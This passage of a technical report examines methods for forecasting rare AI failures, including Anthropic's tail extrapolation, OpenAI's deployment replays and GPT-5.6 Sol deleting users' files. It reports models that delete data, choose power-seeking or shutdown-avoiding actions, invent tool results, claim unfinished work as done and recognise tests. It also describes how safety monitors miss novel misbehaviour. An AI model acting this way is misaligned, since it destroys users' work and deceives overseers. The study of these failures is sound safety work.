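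Reichherzer and colleagues could recognize these errors only because they had also counted the failures directly, which the method is meant to make unnecessary. Their straight-line estimate was much closer on the encryption task, at 1.3 times the counted rate, but on another task it was only 12% of the counted rate. They tested short pieces of code with fixed prompts. The method also requires the full token probabilities from the models before and after training, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial coding agents, so usually only the developer could use it on them.

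## Extrapolating from a small test to a large release: Anthropic's forecasting study

Importance sampling estimates a rate from failures that a test has produced, but a developer may have no failures and still need to know whether thousands of users would run into one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, measured how close a model came to failing on each of 100 to 1,000 test queries, then extended the trend to as many as 500,000 queries. They tested requests for dangerous information and multiple-choice questions about how an AI would act. They did not forecast coding errors, and it is uncertain how well the method would work for coding agents.

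### Elicitation probability and three measures of risk

The elicitation probability of a query (one fixed prompt) is the chance that the model produces the unwanted behavior in a single run. Evaluators estimate it by running the query many times. If an agent asked to tidy a folder deletes the wrong files in 3 of 10,000 runs, the estimated probability is 0.03%, and a single test would almost certainly not show the problem.

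Small probabilities of this kind are common. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk for a release with n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%, so it counts only queries that trigger the behavior routinely. The aggregate risk is the chance of seeing the behavior at least once if each query runs once:

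aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. For deleted files, the aggregate risk is probably the most useful measure, because one bad run can destroy the data.

### Fitting a line to the highest scores

The worst query in a release of 100,000 is typically so extreme that only about 1 in 100,000 queries matches it. A test of 1,000 queries will probably contain nothing like it, so the evaluator has to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

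ψ = −log(−log p)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p and goes to infinity as p approaches 1, so extending a trend in the scores cannot produce a probability above 100%.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The assumption of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to predict floods. Under fairly broad conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution by analogy with how a model's error falls during training. This makes the straight line a reasonable guess, but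 they don't prove that it holds.

They find a and b by ordinary least squares from the ten highest scores in the test. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S is 1/n at that score, and

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Because log(1/n) is −log n, this gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting the score back gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The published formula for Q(n) has a minus sign before b, which appears to be a misprint because it doesn't follow from the line above it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign.

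Suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The values of −log p are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in n divides −log p by 1.5. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase does the same. For 10,000 queries, −log p is 6.1, a probability of about 0.2%. For 100,000 queries, the forecast is 1.7%, but the misprinted sign would make it 99.6%.

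| Queries in the release | Forecast for the worst query | Chance of at least one failure, with one run per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 74% |

In a release of a million queries, even the worst query fails in only about 7% of its runs, but at least one failure across all the queries is likely. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the aggregate risk could be high even though no single query was very risky. The line also gives the behavior frequency, which is the fraction of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 1%, that fraction is about 1 in 51,000.

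The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. If the 1-in-1,000 query had a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 1.7% to 3.9%. If the probability were 5 × 10⁻⁵, the forecast would fall to 0.6%. Using ten scores instead of two reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and the method gives no margin of error.

### Accuracy on requests for dangerous information

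For the main experiment, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They mostly measured the probability that a model would answer with one fixed sentence containing harmful information. Evaluators can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities in one pass, without sampling answers.

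To check the worst-query forecasts, Anthropic's researchers split the queries into small test sets and separate release sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the highest probability in the release set. For the aggregate risk, they drew repeatedly from the same queries to simulate releases of up to 500,000. Their baseline, which they call the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

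| Forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, one key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst query, multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, multiple choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The straight line did better on every measure, but its errors were still large. For the worst query, its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 2,500. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives only a more favorable figure of 86% within a factor of ten when forecasting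 from 900 queries to 90,000.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The straight line underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the straight line's average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, but the baseline's by less than 0.1.

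The worst-query results for large releases come from fewer comparisons than you might expect from the number of queries. Each subject has 100,000 queries, which leaves room for only one release set of 50,000 or more, so 19 subjects and four models give at most 76 comparisons at each of these sizes.

Angell and colleagues criticize the use of a fixed sentence because its probability leaves out the many other ways a model can word the same dangerous information. The experiment therefore shows that the probability of a particular sentence follows a fairly predictable trend, which is weaker evidence about the probability of a harmful answer.

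### Repeated sampling

Jones and colleagues checked this in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 answers per query where failures were rare, and counted any answer containing a relevant key word. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest failure rate among up to 10,000 queries.

The average error was 12 percentage points according to the appendix and 17 according to the main text. Assuming that the release would be no worse than the test gave an error of 29 points. In cases where no test query had a probability above 50% but one in the release did, the forecast was also above 50% three quarters of the time. These results are better evidence for the method than the fixed sentences provide, but the failures were common enough to appear within a few hundred samples.

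For rarer failures, too few samples can create a trend that doesn't exist. Suppose every query has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and an evaluator runs each of 1,000 queries 100 times. By chance, about five queries will fail twice and about 90 will fail once, so about half of the ten highest estimates will be 2% and the rest 1%. Fitting a line to these ten estimates gives a forecast of about 18% for the worst of 100,000 queries, 180 times the true value.

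### Multiple-choice questions about an AI's actions

Jones and colleagues' experiment on what they call misaligned actions is closer to ordinary use, because the queries weren't attacks. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions in each of 107 questions. One of the two actions would help the AI gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The model only chose a letter and had no tools to act on its choice, so the results are weak evidence of what an agent with a command line would do.

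The straight-line forecast's average error for the worst system prompt was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Anthropic emphasizes this difference in its summary, but the average includes questions where a system prompt in the test already made the bad choice more likely than not. On questions where none did, which are the ones where a developer would need a forecast, the error was 14 points for the straight line and 18 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the straight line's error was slightly larger than the baseline's, at 7 points compared with 6.

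Anthropic's researchers also used the forecasts to choose whether a cheap model that could write many attack queries or an expensive one that could write fewer should be used on a fixed budget. Their choice was correct in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always using the model that was better more often. When the choice changed the result by more than a factor of 100, it was correct 79% of the time. A developer could use this method to find failures even if the forecasts were inaccurate.

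### When the highest test scores are misleading

Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment independently. Schwarzer and Niekum ran the closest test, but they chose other tasks because a replication would have meant releasing potentially dangerous material. They applied the same method to real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word.

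For all eleven open models they tested, the forecast was too low at some release sizes. At each model's worst size, the true probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to forecast. These figures probably exaggerate the usual error, because they come from the release size where each model's forecast was worst and from tests of just 44 prompts, less than half the smallest number Jones and colleagues used.

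Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several causes. One is chance variation in the ten highest scores, which tends to make the forecast too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated the worst query about two thirds of the time. The tail may also curve, which makes the forecast too low if the scores rise faster than the line and too high if they level off. In another test on WildChat, with 5,000 prompts, the forecast was on average too high for four of five measures, including toxicity and response length.

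The most dangerous error occurs when the release contains a rare kind of query that the test lacks. Suppose the earlier example describes a coding agent's ordinary requests, but 1 request in 10,000 also gives the agent the password to a live database, and the agent deletes the database in 5% of those runs. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing no such request. If it contains none, the line forecasts about 1.3 deletions in a million requests, when the true number is about 6.3. The test would not reveal the error, because the ordinary requests could fit the line perfectly.

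Jones and colleagues had less of this problem because the same model wrote all the queries on a subject from the same instructions. Real users' queries vary more. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if scores on common inputs are a poor guide to scores on rare ones, no forecasting formula can fix the problem, so they train the model itself to make its failures follow the line.

In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. For a simple agent that moves around a grid and avoids traps, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 14. On WildChat, the first attempt made the models reply mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept the answers normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. A model can also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so Schwarzer and Niekum recommend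 checking the training with measurements that it never used.

### What a forecast of destructive commands would require

A developer would need an elicitation probability for each request, and estimating these by running a coding agent repeatedly takes a lot of compute. Testing 1,000 requests with 500 runs each takes 500,000 runs, and a request that leads to a deletion once in 10,000 runs would have a 95% chance of producing none in its 500. If the developer instead ran 500,000 different requests once each and saw no deletions, the 3/n bound on the overall rate would be 6 in a million, without any assumption about the shape of the tail. The forecast saves work mainly when the developer can calculate the scores from a model's probabilities with little compute.

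Jones and colleagues suggest saving computation by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the worst. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses most of its samples on the prompts that succeed least often, because pass@k for large k depends on the lowest probabilities, while the worst-query forecast depends on the highest. The pass@k method assumes that every attempt starts afresh, so it doesn't cover an agent that reads an error message and tries again.

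A developer could score an agent with less computation by stopping a recorded session just before a risky step and calculating the probability that the next command deletes a particular folder. The score must also account for how often the agent reaches that step. If it does so in 1 of 200 runs and then issues the command with a probability of 2%, the elicitation probability is 0.01%. Agents can also delete files with many different commands or write a script that does it, so the probability of one exact command, like the probability of one fixed sentence, leaves out other ways to produce the same result. If the agent reasons before acting, the probability of the command also depends on that reasoning.

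Newer methods are designed to estimate such probabilities without a fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling could supply the scores for a forecast, but they tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason first. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling from the original model and periodically shifting effort to partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) adapts methods from statistical physics. Yang and colleagues tried that approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000 and found none of them.

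Searches of this kind need a measure of how close an unfinished run is to failure. Yang and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no event, such as an agent deleting important data, doesn't provide one. An agent about to delete a database would score the same as one reading a manual, because neither has deleted anything yet. A developer could give partial scores for steps such as finding a password or listing the files in a live system, but a search based on those scores could miss deletions that happen through other steps.

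The test requests would also have to come from the usage distribution, including users' permissions and files. Jones and colleagues assume that the test and the release have the same distribution, and suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. Schwarzer and Niekum broke this assumption in the password game by testing only the mildest attacks and then using stronger ones in the release. The average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

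Wording affects these probabilities too. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst of 25 rewrites. They then used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But nearly every request had rewrites in both groups, and the second group was only 2.3 times as large, so this was much easier than forecasting a new release.

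Jones and colleagues did not compare any forecast with real traffic after a release, which OpenAI later did with a different method. They suggest continuing the measurements after release and updating the line as new queries arrive. For a coding agent, this would help the developer notice when users start giving it riskier jobs, though even the first such job could end in a deletion.

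## Replaying real conversations before release: OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will give bad replies without using a trend line. Before a release, it takes conversations people had with the previous model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. After the release, it counts bad replies in real conversations and compares the two rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their typical forecast for ChatGPT was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, but a few forecasts were far too low. They also replayed the work of coding agents, but had less evidence that those forecasts were right.

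### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has six steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
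4. Add any important discoveries to the list, write grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior, and then freeze them.
5. Count the share of new replies that the grader flags for each kind. These shares are the forecasts.
6. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results.

Freezing the graders ensures that a change in the measured failure rate doesn't come from a change in the grading. The final check, however, compares one set of grader verdicts with another. If the grader misses half of all failures both before and after the release, the forecast can look perfect while the true failure rate is twice the forecast rate.

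The method replays only one reply per conversation, so it does not capture how users respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

OpenAI's older tests use hard prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. Like tests built from bug reports, they don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable replies to 21% of the hard prompts about harassment, but in ordinary use the rate was 63 per 100,000 replies, more than 300 times lower.

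### Forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior

The chat study used about 1.3 million conversations, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The conversations took place between August 2025 and March 2026 and came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

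The researchers left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, along with business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from outside programs that call the models directly. The accuracy figures for chat therefore don't measure how well the method works for coding agents. None of the 20 kinds of misbehavior concerned faulty code, either. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine were types of misaligned behavior, such as inventing search results.

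The simulation's most favorable result was in predicting whether the rate of a type of harmful content would rise or fall from one release to the next. Among the nine types that the hard prompts cover, there were 13 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the 13 cases involved extremist content, where no model failed on any of the hard prompts, and the researchers scored the resulting ties as wrong predictions. Without those three, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. That still favors the simulation, but ten cases are too few to say by how much.

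The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time across all kinds of misbehavior with changes this large, including the 11 that hard prompts don't cover.

Forecasting the actual rate is more useful than forecasting whether it will rise or fall, but harder to get right. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

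| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
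| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. GPT-5.4 misstated tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%.

### Where the forecasts failed

The last row shows the worst error, a forecast for calculator hacking that was 21 times too low. Calculator hacking means using a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. In 200,000 replies, the forecast rate would produce about 3 cases and the real rate about 70, so chance can't explain the gap. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of only 3.2. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors as large as the 21-fold one limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

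Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. For a release decision, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate.

The researchers had also predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption that every rate stays the same, but it didn't. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of failures that later occurred. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). This average depends mostly on a few behaviors because the score gives the most weight to errors that involve many cases. The forecasts for untrue facts and calculator hacking worsened the average most, and the good forecast for tool results offset much of their effect.

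Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, which matter more. It beat the assumption of no change on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other nine. However, assuming no change is bound to do badly on rates that change, and a developer doesn't know before the release which ones will. The split shows that the simulation contains information about large changes, but a developer can't use it to tell which forecasts to believe.

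The comparison with hard prompts is also less secure than it first appears. The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. These didn't significantly beat either the hard prompts (p = 0.13) or the assumption of no change (p = 0.64). The researchers then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before the team had looked at the real rates. These significantly beat the hard prompts (p = 0.006). The team later found a mistake that had weakened the hard-prompt forecasts, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. Because they made the correction after seeing the real rates, they don't treat this result as confirmation.

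### Errors from the replay environment

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model for different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the model's real environment (the software, settings and tools around it). To isolate the effect of the environment, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the environment. To isolate the effect of different conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users with its replies to GPT-5.2's users.

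Flaws in the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product's, and they say they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking requires a browser tool, so an imperfect copy of the product could suppress it.

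This is encouraging, since a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will do. But the repairs aren't complete. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI repeated the check with GPT-5.5 and found that the environment alone caused a median error of a factor of 1.5. Several of the errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI had also changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare its earlier chat forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened, so the sixth step of the method failed for that release.

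The effect of changing conversations is small, but it may grow if people give a much better model new kinds of work and wider permissions. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method can handle such a large change.

Misbehavior rates vary over time even without a new model. For a typical behavior, the rate changed more from week to week within one release than between releases, although OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers had sampled from long periods to get a broad mix of conversations, but they now think using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

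### Tests that a model can recognize

Replaying real conversations may also show a model's usual behavior more accurately, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual and make its failures look too rare. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for what they call metagaming, or thinking about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

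| Source of the transcripts | GPT-5.2 says it is a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 29% |
| MonorepoBench (OpenAI's private coding test) | 99.5% | 17% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| Tests that tempt a model to cheat | 100% | 76% |

The replayed conversations were about as hard to identify as the real ones. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests were school assignments or users trying out what the model could do.

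The 100% for SWE-bench comes from GPT-5.2's answers to a direct question afterwards, so it doesn't mean that the model always knew it was being tested while it worked. Those answers often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-like format or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The 29% is better evidence of what the model was thinking during the task. Thinking about a unit test can be a normal part of programming, and the model's reasoning on SWE-bench never mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment.

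The real conversations came from ChatGPT and the SWE-bench transcripts from a coding agent, so the comparison also mixes the difference between real use and a benchmark with the difference between chat and agentic coding. Real coding sessions would have been a fairer match. The results still give reason to doubt that an agent behaves the same way on a benchmark as in someone's project.

### Replaying the work of a coding agent

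A chat reply can be replayed from the conversation alone, but a coding agent's next step depends on files, servers and the results of earlier commands. One session can include hundreds of commands. By the time of the replay, the files have changed and the servers may no longer exist. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

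Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator returns what the real system would probably have returned. The researchers used it to replay about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. GPT-5.4 had been the original agent, and the still unreleased GPT-5.5 took its place. The simulator had four aids:

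- **The original session.** If the new agent repeats an old command, the simulator can return the old result. It can also reproduce failures such as a broken connection, which matter because unexpected errors often lead to misbehavior.
- **The project's code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run commands on this copy in a closed container, as long as they don't need a network or other outside systems.
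- **A database of commands and responses from other sessions.** This shows what the output of a particular tool usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up information but can't change anything.

To test the result, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid also helped on its own.

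This shows only that one model couldn't tell simulated sessions from real ones, which doesn't establish that the agent would have done the same things in real use. The researchers had also tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, although they improved the judge along the way. When OpenAI later had GPT-5.6 Sol judge its own replays, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time. The drop could mean that the judge was better, that the simulation was worse, or both.

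The simulator is probably least reliable for destructive actions. Williams and colleagues note that the original session is less useful when the new agent takes a very different path. Suppose the old agent listed some cloud servers and asked which ones to delete, while the new one deletes them all without asking. The simulator has no record of that deletion and only read-only access to the servers, so it has to invent the command's output. A grader can still count the command as a failure, but whether the agent then stops, apologizes or also deletes the backups depends on that invented output.

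### What the replay predicted for GPT-5.5

To check the simulator, the researchers first replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. The misbehavior rates were similar to the real ones, and OpenAI describes them as "just about" within the error bars. When the researchers replayed the sessions with GPT-5.5, it misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The paper doesn't compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's actual record as a coding agent.

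In the comparison reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), both models continued the same sessions, so a flaw in the simulator should affect them about equally. A monitor, another language model, graded the severity of misbehavior in each run from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse in several categories, but nearly all of the extra misbehavior was minor. It was more likely to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on which code it could change, and start making changes when the user had only asked a question.

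The rate at severity 3 was 0.01% for both models, and no run reached severity 4. On the similar scale that OpenAI used for its next model, severity 3 includes deleting data from cloud storage without asking. One model's rate could still be three times the other's, because anything from 0.005% to 0.015% rounds to 0.01%. If the comparison used about 120,000 runs per model, 0.01% is about 12 runs, so few that the test would miss even a doubling of the rate about half the time.

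The monitor was good at finding severe misbehavior of known kinds. OpenAI tested it ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that people had rated as severity 3, and it gave them at least that rating 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline cases, it did so 69% of the time. To test it on unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, OpenAI removed each known kind from the monitor's instructions in turn. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severity 3 cases as severity 3, though it still gave 95% of them at least a 2. Since people mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, they could easily have overlooked a new kind of severe failure. OpenAI says it is adding a way to send reviewers unusual cases with lower ratings.

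The same system card includes a conventional test in which an agent has to avoid destroying a user's changes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.86. In a harder version, where the agent has to undo its own work after a long session without touching the user's, GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work only 57% of the time. GPT-5.5 looks slightly safer than GPT-5.4 in the conventional test but slightly less safe in the replay. These results can both be right because the conventional test measures what an agent does in a difficult situation, while the replay also reflects how often such situations arise.

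OpenAI treats the coding replay as evidence about risks inside the company, because its employees use the agent differently from the public. It later used the same approach to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5.

### The smallest rate that a replay can detect

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even this limit is optimistic, because a replay of 200,000 messages would contain one failure of that frequency on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. If it contained none, the 3/n bound would rule out only rates above about 1 in 67,000. With 20 messages per session, a rate of 1 in 200,000 messages is about 1 in 10,000 sessions.

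The upper bound on the failure rate is higher for the coding replay. If the monitor found no deletions in 120,000 runs, the bound would be 1 in 40,000 runs, or 1 in 20,000 if the monitor caught only half of all deletions.

An audit can find a kind of misbehavior that nobody has listed only if the sampled conversations contain cases of it and the audit detects the pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times. It found none in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, so they concluded that no new kind of misaligned behavior had a rate above 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%). At that rate, a behavior would occur 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.

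The main evidence that the audit works comes from calculator hacking, the only significant new misbehavior that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit found it when they later ran it on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so the researchers could have caught the problem before the release. They call this evidence limited because it is one success with a fairly common behavior.

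OpenAI gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs in 1 of 10 million conversations, which the method would miss. A replay of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. For future versions, OpenAI proposes stratified sampling, which would replay more of the conversations where misbehavior is likely and then correct for the uneven sample, as in importance sampling.

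Selecting which sessions to replay could greatly reduce the number needed to test a coding agent. Suppose that 1% of sessions give the agent permission to delete live data, and that all harmful deletions happen in those sessions. Replaying 120,000 of them would reveal as much about deletions as replaying 12 million random sessions. The developer would still need about 12 million recorded sessions and a reliable way to find the relevant ones. The correction also can't account for risks that are absent from the old sessions. For example, if nobody gave the previous agent access to a production database, replaying its sessions won't show what the new agent does with one.

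### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use the method with public ones. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. Volunteers had these conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, so the conversations were two to three years old when replayed.

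Forecasts from WildChat were still informative, but their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a misbehavior, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing a model's full reasoning helps a grader recognize deception, but outsiders usually can't see it. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviors from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

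*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The replayed conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though they originally came from models without that behavior. But the forecasts were imprecise, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most relevant to agents, such as misstating tool results, than for the others. The conversations also had little in common with long coding sessions, since about two thirds had no more than two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

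An outside auditor can still use WildChat to compare companies, which rarely share private data with one another. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and had GPT-5.4 flag misaligned behavior. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of the 55 pairs.

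The judge may have favored other OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that both methods may mostly measure common faults, such as made-up facts, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence about rare, severe ones. With 10,000 prompts per model, even finding no failures would rule out only failure rates above 0.03%.

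Outsiders would need a public collection of recorded agent sessions, including files and tool responses, to audit coding agents this way. They would also need a developer willing to check their forecasts against its private data.

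## A warning before release and deleted files after it: GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, users reported that OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their files and databases while working as a coding agent. OpenAI had partly predicted this. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, warned that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI judged the absolute rates to be low. OpenAI based the warning on replayed coding sessions. In its separate test of destructive actions, Sol scored only slightly worse than GPT-5.5.

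### The destructive-action test

A coding agent can destroy data while following an ordinary instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives the examples "clean the folder" and "reset the branch". To clean a folder, an agent may run `rm -rf`, which deletes everything in it without a confirmation prompt. To reset a branch (one line of work in a project), it may run `git reset --hard`, which discards changes the user hasn't saved to the project's history.

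OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to try such commands when a user edited files while the agent was working. It therefore added a simulated user to the training who kept making edits that conflicted with the agent's, and rewarded the model for not undoing the user's edits. It then built a test in which the agent has to finish a coding task without overwriting changes and data that the testers have placed in its way.

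The system cards don't define the score exactly, but it appears to be the share of runs in which the agent destroys nothing it should have kept. The table also shows how often the agent preserved the user's work in the harder clean-up test, where it had to undo only its own changes.

| Model | Destructive-action avoidance | User's work preserved in the clean-up test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | not reported |
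| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 |
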